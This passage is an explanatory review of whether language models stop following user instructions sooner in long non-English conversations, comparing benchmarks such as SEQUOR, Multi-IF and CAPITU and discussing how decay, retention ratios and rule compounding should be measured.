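# Does instruction adherence decay faster in long non-English conversations?

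## What instruction adherence is and how its decay is measured

Instruction adherence is how reliably a language model does what people tell it to do. Many instructions apply to every reply that follows. Suppose a user opens a conversation with the rule "never use bullet points". The model answers in plain paragraphs at turn 2, but when the user asks for the pros and cons of two phones at turn 20, it returns a bulleted list. The user hasn't withdrawn the rule, and it is still at the top of the conversation.

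Lapses like this are common enough in English that researchers have built tests for them. Models also tend to follow instructions less well in other languages. It is harder to tell whether they stop following a rule sooner in Hindi or Thai than in English, because most tests with long conversations are in English and most multilingual tests are short. Multi-IF, for example, covers eight languages but stops at three turns.

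In *When LLMs Forget What They Believe*, Zhu and Yuan (2026) told Claude Sonnet 4.6 at turn 8 to write as a formal Victorian correspondent, without contractions or slang. It did so through turn 15, but at turn 16, after an emotional message from the user, it replied "That's a great point!" In another of their cases, GPT-5.4 was told not to recommend any product above $50, and eight turns later it recommended headphones at $349. Other rules fail much sooner. In an example from *Role-aware Heuristic Episodic Attention for Conversational LLMs* (2026), a model told to begin every response with the letter r did so at turn 1 but not at turn 4 or 10.

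### Turns, tokens and judges

A turn is one user message together with the model's reply. Models read and write text as tokens, units that are often pieces of words. To produce the reply at turn 20, a model takes in the conversation so far, including its own 19 earlier replies. All of this has to fit into the context window, the largest number of tokens the model can take in at once. *Beyond Single-Turn*, a survey by Li, Shen and colleagues (2025), points out that a long conversation may outgrow the window, and then the software around the model has to cut or summarise the history. This can remove a rule from turn 1.

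Instructions can also come before the conversation starts, in a system prompt, which a product's developer usually writes. *COMPLEXIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) treats the system prompt as turn 0. This is convenient because we can then think of it as one more early message whose rules should hold to the end.

Adherence at a given turn is the share of the instructions in force at that turn that the reply satisfies. If three instructions apply and the reply satisfies two, adherence is 67%. Only instructions in force count because users change their minds. *When Instructions Change* (Yang, 2026) separates two errors, breaking an instruction that still applies and continuing to follow one that the user has revoked. Adherence as defined here measures only the first.

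A short program can check whether a reply meets a word limit or contains bullet points, but no program reliably recognises a snarky tone. For rules like that, researchers use a model judge, which is a language model that grades another model's replies. The practice spread with MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn dialogues from 2023 on which, as Li and colleagues recount, strong model judges agreed with human graders more than 80% of the time. Like the models they grade, judges are weaker in low-resource languages, which have little text available for training.

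### How far adherence falls in English

Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026), in *SEQUOR*, measured adherence in English over 1,400 conversations of 50 turns each. They wanted rules that people actually give, so they had a model extract them from the English part of a collection of a million real chats. To be kept, a rule had to make sense for at least 70% of a sample of 100 tasks. Models also had to break it in at least 70% of replies when nobody had asked for it, which removed rules such as "Answer in proper English". Finally, three model judges had to agree at least 70% of the time on whether a reply met it. The remaining 1,446 rules include "Don't use any pronouns", "Always use emoticons in replies" and "Include grammar mistakes".

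The user's side of each conversation is a fixed list of 50 questions, which a model wrote for an invented person going through an invented day. Every tested model therefore receives the same user messages, with its own earlier replies between them. The conversations differ in how the rules are introduced. Some have one rule from the start, some have three from the start, some add rules one at a time up to three, some replace an old rule with a new one every few turns, and some mix these patterns at random.

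An open-weight model, GPT-oss-120B, judged whether each reply followed each rule. To test this judge, Canaverde and colleagues paired 500 rules with 500 tasks and had two commercial models write one answer that obeyed each rule and one that broke it. The judge classified 93.55% of these answers correctly, including 98.8% of the violations but only 88.3% of the obedient answers. These error rates make measured adherence somewhat lower than true adherence, and they also shrink changes in it. With one rule in force, a true fall of 30 points would show up as about 26. The judge is given only the rule and a single answer, so a long conversation cannot directly affect its verdict. However, the test used answers to single requests, and error rates could differ for replies written at turn 50.

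The table shows how much accuracy fell between turn 1 and turn 50, both on average across eleven models and for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, which ranked best overall. The falls are in percentage points, although Canaverde and colleagues write them with a percent sign.

| How the rules arrive | Average fall (points) | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite (points) |
|---|---|---|
| One rule at turn 1 | 26 | 10.5 |
| Three rules at turn 1 | 38 | 24 |
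| Rules added one at a time, up to three | 63 | 40 |
| Random mix of adding and replacing | 27 | 9 |

Individual models varied widely around these averages. With a single rule, GLM-4.7-Flash lost 4.5 points, less than Gemini did, while the small model Gemma3-4B lost 54.5. Ten of the eleven models are open-weight and the eleventh is a light version of Gemini, so the averages are a poor guide to how the largest commercial systems perform.

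Much of the 63-point figure is probably not decay. Canaverde and colleagues count a turn as successful only if the reply satisfies every rule then in force. When rules arrive one at a time, turn 1 tests one rule and turn 50 tests three. A model that met any single rule 90% of the time at every turn would score 90% at turn 1 and about 73% at turn 50 (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9), a fall of 17 points without any decay. The one-rule condition avoids this problem, so its 26-point figure is the cleanest English baseline.

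The fall does not seem to come simply from conversations outgrowing the context window. Conversations with one rule averaged about 41,000 tokens, well inside the 128,000 to 256,000 that most of the models accept, though some ran over and lost their oldest turns. The random mix is a better check because every live rule appeared somewhere in the previous 15 turns, and average accuracy still fell by 27 points. Models could also still follow a new rule late in a conversation. Whenever a new rule replaced an old one, accuracy returned to about its turn-1 level, then declined faster than it had the first time.

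Canaverde and colleagues filtered out non-English chats and rules, and the user writes in English throughout. A few rules ask for replies in another language ("Reply in Hindi", "Communicate completely in Dutch"), but the published results do not report those separately.

### Evidence that decay is smaller or later

Other English tests show less decay, at least over shorter conversations. Xu and colleagues tested 14 models on conversations of four to ten user turns and found no effect of length. Models met rules from the opening message as often as rules from the latest one. Having more rules at once did lower the share of tasks on which a model met every rule, from 33.4% with one rule to 12.5% with three, but the share of individual rules met stayed roughly flat.

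As Xu and colleagues note, this does not contradict the 50-turn results, since decay may need more than ten turns to appear. They also score only the final reply, and a strong model wrote all the earlier ones in advance, so the conversation never contains the tested model's own lapses. In *SEQUOR* it does, and a bulleted list at turn 12 may make another more likely at turn 13. Neither study isolates that effect.

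Zhu and Yuan tested seven newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with one rule per conversation. The average score barely changed, from 90.9% at turn 3 to 90.0% at turn 12, and most of the failures came from Gemini 3.1 Pro. In a follow-up with 12 scenarios, GPT-5.4 scored 91.7% at both turn 12 and turn 50, but in another with 40 scenarios, it fell from 96% to 82.5%. The larger follow-up also required the reply to carry out the immediate request properly, which may account for some of the difference. The samples are small, and the tables do not always agree. GPT-5.4-mini has an overall score of 98.4% in one table, but its five category scores in another average about 89%.

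Each time the model failed to follow a rule, they also copied the conversation up to that point and asked the model, in the copy, to restate its instructions. It could do so in 70 of 79 cases. In most failures, then, the rule was available but the model did not apply it, so a larger context window would not have helped. A common explanation, which *DIAL* (2026) states in passing, is that a model's attention to an early instruction weakens as the conversation grows.

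### Separating the start from the fall

A model can be good at following a new rule but bad at continuing to follow it. Yang reran part of *SEQUOR* on three sizes of the Qwen3 model, with three rules from the start and 30 turns. The largest model scored highest at the first scored turn, at 73.5%, but fell 32.5 points and scored lowest at the last. The two smaller models lost 17.5 and 15.9 points. After the models were trained to list the instructions that still applied before answering, all three lost 3 points or less, though the order of their starting scores barely changed. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) reports a similar pattern when the user reveals a task piece by piece. The models that did best when given the whole task at once were not consistently the ones that lost least.

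If starting level and decay can separate between models, they can separate between languages, and any comparison has to keep them apart. Write A(L,t) for adherence in language L at turn t, and let T be the last turn of interest. Then:

- The **starting gap** is A(en,1) − A(L,1), the difference between English and language L at the first turn.
- **Decay** in language L is A(L,1) − A(L,T).
- **Excess decay** is [A(L,1) − A(L,T)] − [A(en,1) − A(en,T)], the decay in language L minus the decay in English on the same conversations.

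Rearranging the terms of excess decay gives [A(en,T) − A(L,T)] − [A(en,1) − A(L,1)], the gap between English and language L at the last turn minus the gap at the first. Excess decay is positive when this gap widens over the conversation.

A score that pools all turns cannot reveal this. Zhu and Yuan translated 30 scenarios into Chinese and Japanese, and GPT-5.4 scored 93.3% in English, 90.0% in Chinese and 86.7% in Japanese. Without a breakdown by turn, the difference could be all starting gap, all excess decay or any mixture. (It is also tiny. Out of 30 scenarios, those scores correspond to 28, 27 and 26 successes.)

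Measured decay also depends on which turn is used as the starting point. Zhu and Yuan define decay as the fall from turn 3 to turn 12, so a rule that fails at turn 2 lowers the starting level. If rules in some language tended to fail right after turn 1, Zhu and Yuan would find a large starting gap and no excess decay.

### Points or proportions

Decay in points has an awkward property: a model that starts low has less to lose. An alternative is the retention ratio, A(L,T)/A(L,1), the fraction of the starting level that survives. With invented numbers, the two measures can point in opposite directions:

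| | Turn 1 | Turn T | Decay | Retention ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 90% | 72% | 18 points | 0.80 |
| Language L | 60% | 45% | 15 points | 0.75 |

Adherence falls by 3 fewer points in language L than in English, so excess decay is −3. But it falls by a larger proportion in language L: a quarter of its starting level, compared with a fifth in English. Someone who reported only one of these measures could defend either answer to whether adherence decays faster in language L, depending on which they chose.

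Psychologists have argued for decades over the same problem in comparing rates of forgetting, because people who learn a list better also start from a higher level. The review *Measuring forgetting* recounts experiments by Slamecka and McElree, who gave people one or three chances to study word lists and tested them immediately, after one day and after five days. Extra study raised the starting level but had little effect on the rate of forgetting, so Slamecka and McElree saw no need to match groups at the start. Rivera-Lares, Logie and colleagues (2022) take the same position in *Rate of forgetting is independent of initial degree of learning*. Loftus (1985) objected in *Evaluating Forgetting Curves*, using a comparison with radioactive decay. A large lump and a small lump of the same radioactive material decay at the same rate, but the large one loses more grams in an hour, so equal losses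 in points can hide unequal rates.

Loftus proposed instead comparing how long each group takes to fall from a given level to a given lower one. With the invented numbers, this means timing the fall from 60% to 45% in both languages. English has only fallen to 72% by turn T, so the comparison would require longer conversations. If English kept losing the same proportion per turn, it would take about 29% more turns than language L to fall from 60% to 45%, and adherence would indeed decay faster in language L. But a constant proportional loss is an assumption about the shape of the curve, and two points cannot test it.

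Counting how many turns a model lasts before it fails is a poor way to compare decay between languages, because the count also depends on how well the model follows instructions at the start. *One Battle After Another* (Jia, Shen and colleagues, 2025) continued each conversation until the model failed three turns in a row. GPT-5 lasted about 19 turns, 14 of them fully successful. After a failed turn it succeeded on the next one 29% of the time, so a broken rule does not always stay broken. If two models had no decay at all, and one succeeded on 70% of turns and the other on 50%, each turn independent of the last, the first would last about 51 turns on average before three straight failures and the second 14. That difference would come entirely from their starting success rates.

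Strict scoring, which counts only replies that meet every rule, can mislead in a similar way. Suppose three independent rules are in force, and adherence to each falls from 95% to 90% in English and from 80% to 75% in language L. Both drops are 5 points, so excess decay per rule is zero. Under strict scoring, English falls from about 86% to 73% and language L from 51% to 42%, so excess decay is about −4 points, entirely because of the scoring method. A fair comparison would need the score for each rule separately, the full curve over turns, and both decay in points and the retention ratio.

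There are three rival views of how language affects adherence. The first is that adherence decays faster outside English, so excess decay is positive and the gap keeps widening as the conversation continues. The second is that languages start at different levels of adherence but then decline about equally, so excess decay is close to zero. The third, more sceptical view is that much of the measured gap at any turn comes from faulty translations and from judges that grade some languages less accurately, so the models' behaviour differs less across languages than their scores do.

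## The view that adherence decays faster outside English

If adherence does decay faster outside English, a test that stops after one reply underestimates the gap between the languages.

Several factors could make adherence decay faster outside English. Models learn mostly from English text, and long non-English conversations are probably even rarer in training data than other non-English text. Many languages need more tokens than English for the same content, which puts an early rule further back in the context. Small initial differences in adherence could also grow if each violation makes another more likely.

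Earlier replies seem to affect how well a model follows instructions later in a conversation. For *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues (2026) sampled 200 three-turn conversations from Multi-IF. They had one model write the first two replies and another write the third, and compared this with the second model writing all three. GPT-5-nano satisfied every rule at turn 3 about 13 percentage points more often when Claude Sonnet 4.5 had written the earlier replies than when it had written them itself. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so about 8 points less often when GPT-5-nano had written them. Most pairings made less difference, and only 18 of 72 reached significance at the 95% level. The researchers think the later model tends to continue the formatting habits already in the conversation. If models make more mistakes early in Hindi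 conversations, those mistakes could therefore cause others, but this is still a guess because the results pool all languages.

The main evidence on languages comes from *Multi-IF* (He, Jin and colleagues, 2024), which tested 14 models on 4,501 three-turn conversations in eight languages. All the models date from 2024, and even the best of them, such as o1-preview and Llama 3.1 405B, are now far behind the frontier.

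### How Multi-IF works

He and colleagues at Meta started from IFEval, a set of English requests with rules that a program can check. They used each request as the first turn of a conversation. For turns 2 and 3, they picked a type of rule at random and had Llama 3.1 405B write a user message around it. One conversation opens with a request for a poem in four marked sections, and the next message asks for everything in capital letters. They also used Llama to find rules that contradict each other, such as a short summary followed by a minimum of 800 words, and people then removed the conflicts.

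Llama translated the conversations into French, Hindi, Italian, Portuguese, Chinese, Spanish and Russian. Annotators for each language checked that the translations were faithful and sounded native, and rewrote 15% of them on average. He and colleagues left rules out of languages where they don't apply, such as rules about capital letters in Chinese. They also removed translations with sensitive content. As a result, the English set is larger than the others and has a different mix of rules, so any excess decay computed from Multi-IF is approximate.

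Each model sees its own earlier replies, and the rules accumulate. The reply at turn 3 should satisfy the new rule and every rule from turns 1 and 2, which the user doesn't repeat. At each turn, there are four accuracy scores:

- **Instruction-level strict accuracy** is the share of individual rules that the replies satisfy. This is adherence as defined earlier.
- **Conversation-level strict accuracy** is the share of conversations in which the reply satisfies every rule so far.
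- **Instruction-level and conversation-level loose accuracy** are the same two measures, except that the program ignores the first sentence of the reply. An opener like "Certainly, here is the revised version" then doesn't break a rule about capital letters.

He and colleagues publish only the average of the four scores for each language. Two of the four are all-or-nothing scores, which exaggerate decay when rules accumulate.

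They also define two ratios that come closer to measuring decay. The forgetting ratio is the percentage of rules followed at one turn that the model breaks at the next. The error-correction ratio is the percentage of rules broken at one turn that the model follows at the next. If a model follows a rule in a share *a* of conversations, forgets at rate *f* and corrects at rate *c*, it follows the rule in a share *a*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *a*)*c* at the next turn. With invented values of *a* = 80%, *f* = 15% and *c* = 10%, adherence drops to 70%. If the rates stayed constant, adherence would eventually settle at *c*/(*c* + *f*), or 40%, wherever it started.

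A higher forgetting ratio in Hindi than in English would be good evidence for faster decay, because the ratio counts only rules that the model had already followed. However, He and colleagues report the forgetting and correction ratios by model, not by language. The models forgot more between turns 1 and 2 than between turns 2 and 3, and o1-preview and o1-mini corrected the largest share of their errors, around 25%.

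### Decay by language

The case for faster decay outside English has to rely on the average scores. He et al. publish these for every model, language and turn, but they don't compare how fast scores fall in different languages. The table makes that comparison using the mean across their 14 models. Decay and excess decay are in percentage points, and all figures are calculated from unrounded means.

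| Language | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Decay | Excess decay | Retention ratio | Models with positive excess decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 84.5% | 75.9% | 68.6% | 16.0 | – | 81% | – |
| French | 81.3% | 72.9% | 64.1% | 17.2 | 1.3 | 79% | 9 of 14 |
| Italian | 81.9% | 71.9% | 63.3% | 18.6 | 2.6 | 77% | 13 of 14 |
| Portuguese | 82.0% | 71.0% | 62.8% | 19.2 | 3.2 | 77% | 12 of 14 |
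| Chinese | 76.9% | 66.7% | 58.9% | 18.0 | 2.0 | 77% | 9 of 14 |
| Spanish | 83.1% | 72.1% | 63.1% | 20.1 | 4.1 | 76% | 13 of 14 |
| Hindi | 74.2% | 64.6% | 56.3% | 18.0 | 2.0 | 76% | 10 of 14 |
| Russian | 76.5% | 60.1% | 49.2% | 27.3 | 11.3 | 64% | 14 of 14 |

All seven other languages lose more than English, both in points and as a proportion of their starting scores. The gap with English also widens at both steps in every language except French, where it narrows by 0.2 points at turn 2 before widening at turn 3.

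Loftus's method of comparing falls from the same level also supports the view that adherence decays faster outside English. By turn 2, English has dropped to 75.9%, close to where Chinese, Russian and Hindi begin, and it loses 7.4 points over the next turn. In their first turn-to-turn drop, Hindi loses 9.6 points, Chinese 10.2 and Russian 16.4. This comparison exaggerates the difference a little, because it sets the second drop in English against the first drop in the other languages, and the first drop is larger than the second in every language but French. The first drop in English was 8.6 points.

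Without Russian, however, the effect is small, with excess decay averaging about 2.5 points across the other six languages. The English set takes up more than an eighth of the 4,501 conversations, so the translated sets have fewer than 563 each on average. If the standard deviation of the fall from turn 1 to turn 3 is 30 points across conversations, then 550 conversations give a standard error of about 1.3 points for one language, and more for the difference between two. An excess of 2 points could easily be due to chance. The agreement between models is weaker evidence than it seems, because all 14 answered the same conversations.

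Two models, o1-preview and o1-mini, also account for much of the effect. Without them, excess decay drops to 0.2 points in French and about 1 in Hindi and Chinese, but remains 3.3 in Spanish. At turn 1, o1-preview scored lower in English than in six of the seven other languages. This is strange for a model trained mostly on English, and may mean that the English set was harder for it.

The order of the languages also fits this view poorly. Spanish has twice Hindi's excess decay, but if scarce training text caused faster decay, Hindi should lose much more than Spanish. Hindi does start lower, at 10 points below English compared with 1 point for Spanish, but the two keep the same proportion of their starting scores.

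### Elapsed turns or extra rules

Most of the fall in Multi-IF probably has little to do with the length of the conversation itself. In their English test, where rules don't necessarily pile up, Xu and colleagues estimated that the share of tasks solved rises by 0.53 points per extra turn, with a standard error of 0.46. The 95% interval runs from about −0.4 to +1.4, so a fall of more than half a point per turn is unlikely between 4 and 10 turns. In Multi-IF, the English score falls by 8 points per turn. The two tests differ in their models, rules and earlier replies, but the gap is large, and the likely explanation is the rule that Multi-IF adds at every turn.

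The gap between languages might then widen because following several rules at once is harder in Hindi than in English. *IFMTBench* (2026) tests a similar idea, using single translation requests instead of conversations. It presents the same requests in seven instruction languages, with either one constraint or several. For a very small model, Qwen3.5 0.8B, the relative difference between its best and worst instruction language grew from 26.9% with one constraint to 53.8% with several. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, a much stronger model, it fell from 3.3% to 1.2%. Because each test covers only one reply, these results don't show whether adherence to a rule declines over a conversation.

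### Why Russian falls so far

Russian starts level with Chinese and ends almost 10 points below it. It loses more points than English in every model, from 7 more in Claude 3 Haiku to 22 more in o1-preview. If the models really behave this way, Russian is by far the best example of faster decay.

He and colleagues suggest that the models had too little Russian training data. That seems unlikely to be the main cause. There is far more Russian than Hindi on the web, yet Hindi loses 9 points less. Scarce data should also lower scores at turn 1, but Russian does about as well as Chinese there and better than Hindi.

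Their own error analysis points to another explanation. Russian has unusually many errors in rules about how a reply starts or ends, and Chinese has many too. IFEval has two types of rule in this category: the model must either put the whole reply in double quotation marks or finish with an exact phrase. A program can easily misjudge both in another language. Russian normally uses «angled marks» for quotations, and a program that looks only for straight ones would fail a good reply. He and colleagues describe how they adapted sentence splitting and word counting to other languages, but mention no adaptation for quotation marks. Likewise, if the user's message gave the closing phrase in Russian while the program looked for the English wording, no sensible reply could pass.

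Quotation marks can't be the whole story, because French uses the angled kind too and has the smallest excess decay of all.

A faulty checker would usually lower scores from turn 1 and look like a starting gap. In Multi-IF it can look like decay, because new rules arrive at turns 2 and 3. Suppose the program rejects every Russian reply to a certain type of rule. A conversation that adds this rule at turn 2 loses points from turn 2 onwards, even if the model follows all its instructions. The timing of the Russian losses fits this fairly well, with a drop of 16 points at turn 2, nearly twice the English figure, and 11 at turn 3.

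But start and end rules are probably too rare to explain all 11 points of excess decay in Russian. They make up two of the 30 types from which He and colleagues drew at random, so two draws would give about 13% of conversations at least one. Even if the program rejected all of them, the conversation-level scores would fall by at most 13 points. The instruction-level scores would fall by at most about 4, since at least three rules are in force by turn 3. The average of the two is less than 9 points, and the real figure might be half that, because many of these conversations would have failed on another rule anyway. Either start and end rules came up more often than chance would suggest, or something else also goes wrong in Russian, in the models or in the test.

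The simplest way to find out would be to have Russian speakers read a sample of the replies that the program failed. If they would pass most of those replies, the program is at fault. Someone could also recompute the Russian scores without the start and end rules to see how much of the fall remains.

Calculating the forgetting ratio for Russian alone would also help. The ratio rises when a model follows a rule and later breaks it. If the checker rejects every reply to a rule, the model never gets credit for following it, so its failures don't count as forgetting. A high ratio in Russian would suggest a real failure to keep following rules. A normal one would suggest a faulty checker, a bad translation or a rule that models can't follow in Russian at all. The test isn't perfect, since a model that switched from straight to angled quotation marks between turns would seem to have forgotten the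 rule.

A test written in Russian would avoid the translation problem. MERA's *IFHardBench* has 1,260 Russian questions, each with three to six rules that a program can check. A new test could spread similar rules over several turns.

Newer results give little sign that Russian is especially difficult. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026) compares six models in English and Russian on MultiChallenge, another multi-turn test. The models' Russian scores range from 5 points below their English scores to 2.6 points above. These scores are averages over whole tests, so they can't rule out somewhat faster decay in Russian, but a collapse like the one in Multi-IF would be hard to miss.

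### Newer models

Several groups have run Multi-IF since 2024, but their published results rarely show whether adherence decays faster outside English. Khraishi and colleagues tested nine models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but scored only turn 3 and combined the languages. The *Sabiá-4 Technical Report* (2026) covers the Portuguese part and averages over the three turns. LLM Stats' *Multi-IF Leaderboard* gives one overall score per model, the highest being 80.6%. In *MulDimIF*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained six models with at most 14 billion parameters on single-turn requests with several constraints, and the models' Multi-IF scores improved. That makes sense if much of the difficulty lies in following several rules at once. There appears to be no public breakdown by language and turn for the large models of 2026.

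The closest substitute in a single language is *CAPITU*, a Portuguese test by Bonás, Malaquias Junior and colleagues (2026). They wrote 100 three-turn conversations about Brazilian literature, adding a rule at each turn, and tested 18 models. A program checked whether replies followed the rules, some of which are specific to Portuguese, such as using at least three words ending in "-inho" or "-inha". The average share of replies that satisfied every rule fell from 93.9% at turn 1 to 82.4% at turn 3.

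The size of the drop varied widely between models. GPT-5-mini fell from 100% to 98% and Gemini 3 Flash from 100% to 95%, while Qwen3-235B fell from 94% to 68%. Specialising in Portuguese did not reliably prevent a large drop. Among models from the Brazilian company Maritaca AI, Sabiazinho-4 fell by 5 points and Sabiá-3.1 by 27. These differences between models in one language are much larger than the excess decay of most languages in Multi-IF.

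The test has no English version, so it can't show whether adherence decays faster in Portuguese than in English. It also can't show whether models forget rules stated only in earlier turns, because Bonás and colleagues repeat all the earlier rules in every user message. It does show that some recent models can follow three accumulating rules in Portuguese with almost no loss. A three-turn test is too easy for those models to reveal much difference between languages.

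*Do Multi-Turn Conversational Capabilities Carry Over from Text to Speech?* (2026) presents a newer benchmark that covers more languages. Researchers at Nankai University and Alibaba adapted 354 English conversations, averaging about five user turns, into nine other languages, keeping the content and marking criteria the same. They gave six models each conversation both as speech and as a written transcript, with the earlier assistant replies already filled in. Each model wrote only the last reply, and a model judge graded it.

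On the written transcripts, the languages have very similar scores. The six models' published scores average 56.3% for English, 56.1% for Russian and 56.8% for Chinese. Only Thai, at 51.7%, is more than 2 points below English. In Multi-IF, the gap with English grew by slightly more than 1 point per turn for most languages. At that rate, a language that started level with English would be about 5 points behind by turn 5, but only Thai has a gap close to that size in these transcripts.

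This is some evidence against faster decay in recent models, but it is indirect. The scores also cover memory and consistency, and the conversations never include the models' own earlier mistakes. The only separate results for instruction retention come from speech, where the gaps between languages are larger. Qwen3.8 Omni, the best model on speech, met 89.9% of these criteria in English, 83.8% in Russian and 83.1% in Thai. But the English speakers were human and the others were synthetic. Only one turn was scored, so the results also can't show whether the Thai gap was there from the start.

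### Beyond ten turns

No published study seems to have scored the same instructions turn by turn in several languages for more than three turns. Zhu and Yuan's small comparison of English, Chinese and Japanese combines the results from all turns, and the 50-turn conversations of Canaverde and colleagues are only in English. *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026) has dialogues of 12 to 76 turns, but they are native Chinese dialogues rather than translations of an English set. ONERULER, a multilingual long-text test, varies the length of the input but has no conversations.

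We also can't extend the Multi-IF results to long conversations. Multi-IF's English score shrinks by about 10% per turn, and at that rate it would be below 1% by turn 50. But with a single rule in *SEQUOR*, the average model lost only 26 points over 50 turns. Since the Multi-IF rate is so far off for long conversations in English, we can't use it to predict much about long conversations in Hindi.

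## The view that languages differ in starting level, not in decay

Multi-IF adds a rule at every turn, which could widen the gap between English and Hindi scores even if models never stopped following an earlier rule in either language. Someone who holds this view can therefore accept the Multi-IF scores and still deny that adherence decays faster outside English.

There is good evidence that languages differ in starting level. He et al. found generally higher error rates in Hindi, Russian and Chinese, the three languages in their test that don't use the Latin script. At turn 1, these three scored 8 to 10 points below English, while the other four languages scored only 1 to 3 points below it.

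### How a constant gap can widen

Suppose a model follows any given rule 95% of the time in English and 90% of the time in language L, independently of whether it follows the others. With three rules, it follows all of them 86% of the time in English (0.95³) and 73% of the time in language L (0.90³). The gap grows from 5 points to 13, although the model follows each individual rule as often as before.

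| Rules in force | English | Language L | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 90% | 5 |
| 3 | 86% | 73% | 13 |
| 5 | 77% | 59% | 18 |
| 10 | 60% | 35% | 25 |
| 20 | 36% | 12% | 24 |

The gap peaks at about 26 points with 13 rules. After that it narrows, because the model rarely satisfies every rule in either language.

The retention ratio doesn't fix this. Between one rule and three, the model keeps 90% of its starting score in English but only 81% in language L. Loftus's method of comparing falls from the same level doesn't fix it either. The model scores 90% in English with two rules, the same as in language L with one. Adding one more rule to each then lowers the score by 4.5 points in English and 9 in language L. So the fact that Hindi scores fall more than English scores from a similar level in Multi-IF is weaker evidence for faster decay than it first appears.

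### Whether rules fail independently

Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025), in *When Instructions Multiply*, tested this arithmetic on English requests. They gave models 216 writing tasks, each with one to ten compatible rules in a single message, and checked the replies with a program. Then they tried to predict how often six models from 2024 would satisfy every rule.

The first prediction multiplied each rule's success rate when it was the only rule, and was off by an average of 21 points with five rules and 34 with ten. The second multiplied each rule's success rate when the others were also present, and was off by only 4 points with five rules and 2 with ten. The rules failed almost independently, but models followed each one less often when there were more of them. In an extreme case from a similar test on computer code, Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept to a maximum line length 97% of the time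 when that was the only style rule, but 2% of the time when there were five others.

Newer models also follow rules less reliably when a prompt contains more of them. Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, tested 15 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude 4.7 Opus, with up to 12 rules in one prompt. Failures on different rules were only weakly correlated, with an average coefficient of 0.07. The average success rate for a single rule was about 72%, and each extra rule cut the rate to 92.2% of its previous value. The size of this drop varied widely between models, with each extra rule cutting the rate to 97.7% of its previous value for Claude 4.7 Opus but to 72.1% for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

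The gap between languages could therefore widen as the number of rules grows. Small differences on each rule could compound, or models could find it harder to follow several rules at once in some languages. Either effect would appear even if the user gave all the rules in one message, so neither would be decay in the sense of a model following a rule less reliably as the conversation continues.

### What compounding predicts for Multi-IF

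The Multi-IF averages allow a rough check. In English, the score falls from 84.5% at turn 1 to 68.6% at turn 3, and 0.845 raised to the power of about 2.24 is 0.686. If compounding works the same way in every language, raising each language's turn 1 score to that power should give its turn 3 score.

| Language | Turn 1 | Turn 3, predicted | Turn 3, observed | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
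| French | 81.3% | 62.9% | 64.1% | +1.2 |
| Italian | 81.9% | 64.0% | 63.3% | −0.7 |
| Portuguese | 82.0% | 64.1% | 62.8% | −1.3 |
| Chinese | 76.9% | 55.6% | 58.9% | +3.3 |
| Spanish | 83.1% | 66.1% | 63.1% | −3.0 |
| Hindi | 74.2% | 51.3% | 56.3% | +5.0 |
| Russian | 76.5% | 54.9% | 49.2% | −5.7 |

The differences average out to almost zero. Russian and Spanish fall noticeably further than predicted, and Hindi and Chinese hold up better. Hindi is the strongest evidence against the view that adherence decays faster outside English. It starts lowest, and by this calculation it should have ended 5 points lower than it did.

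However, using a single power has two problems. First, it is strictly right only for a score that counts a reply as successful when it meets every rule, and only half of the Multi-IF score works that way.

The second problem is that the scores are averages over 14 models, and raising an average to a power can exaggerate the fall. In Vasileva's test, models followed each of eight rules 41% of the time on average. Raising 41% to the eighth power gives less than 0.1%, but the models satisfied all eight rules in 5.7% of prompts. Strong models account for most of the successes, and an average doesn't show how strong they are. If half the models followed each rule 80% of the time and the other half 2%, the average would also be 41%, but the models as a group would satisfy all eight rules in about 8% of prompts.

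We can deal with the first problem by calculating the two halves of the score separately. IFEval requests contain one to three rules, so suppose a conversation averages 1.5 rules at turn 1 and 3.5 at turn 3, and the success rate for each rule never changes. English would then lose about 10 points, but it actually loses 16. The other 6 points need a different explanation, such as models following each rule less often when there are more of them.

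On the same assumptions, compounding would produce an average excess decay of 1.8 points in the six languages other than Russian, compared with the 2.5 points observed. The 0.7-point difference could easily be chance. Compounding explains a much smaller share of the excess in Russian (about 3 of the 11 points) and in Spanish (less than 1 of the 4 points).

The mix of rules could explain some of the remaining difference between languages. Vasileva found that with each added rule, adherence drops twice as much for rules about structure, such as an exact number of paragraphs, as for rules about words. The mix differs between languages in Multi-IF, so adherence would fall faster in a language with more structural rules for that reason alone.

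### Where compounding falls short

A model's starting score alone doesn't predict how far it will fall. In the Portuguese test by Bonás and colleagues, Sabiá-3.1 satisfied the rules in 97% of replies at turn 1 but only 70% at turn 3, when it had three rules to follow. It would have scored 91% if it had followed each rule independently 97% of the time. Gemini models also started high but still scored 95% or 96% at turn 3. Since every message repeated the earlier rules, Sabiá-3.1 seems to have been bad at following several at once. If models with similar starting scores in Portuguese can fall by such different amounts, a single model could also start at similar levels in two languages and fall further in one.

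Compounding also can't explain why adherence falls when nobody adds a rule. Canaverde and colleagues tested models in English with one rule throughout, and adherence fell by an average of 26 points over 50 turns. If languages differ in starting level but not in decay over long conversations, that loss must be about the same size in Hindi or Thai.

### Written conversations in ten languages

A test that doesn't keep adding rules would be a better guide. The closest is Omnilingua-AudioMC, the ten-language benchmark from *Do Multi-Turn Conversational Capabilities Carry Over from Text to Speech?*

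The benchmark belongs to a family of tests that began with MultiChallenge, which Scale AI runs in English. In MultiChallenge, people write a yes-or-no question about the final reply to each conversation, and a model judge answers it. The questions cover four skills: keeping to earlier instructions, using facts from earlier turns, staying consistent, and revising earlier work. *MultiChallenge Update* (Gupta and Siegel, 2026) describes revisions to 54 tasks and a new judge that agrees with people over 5 percentage points more often than the old one, so older scores are not directly comparable with newer ones. The best model in March 2026, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 65.67%. Models have improved most at keeping to instructions and using earlier facts, but they still average only about 38.5% on revision.

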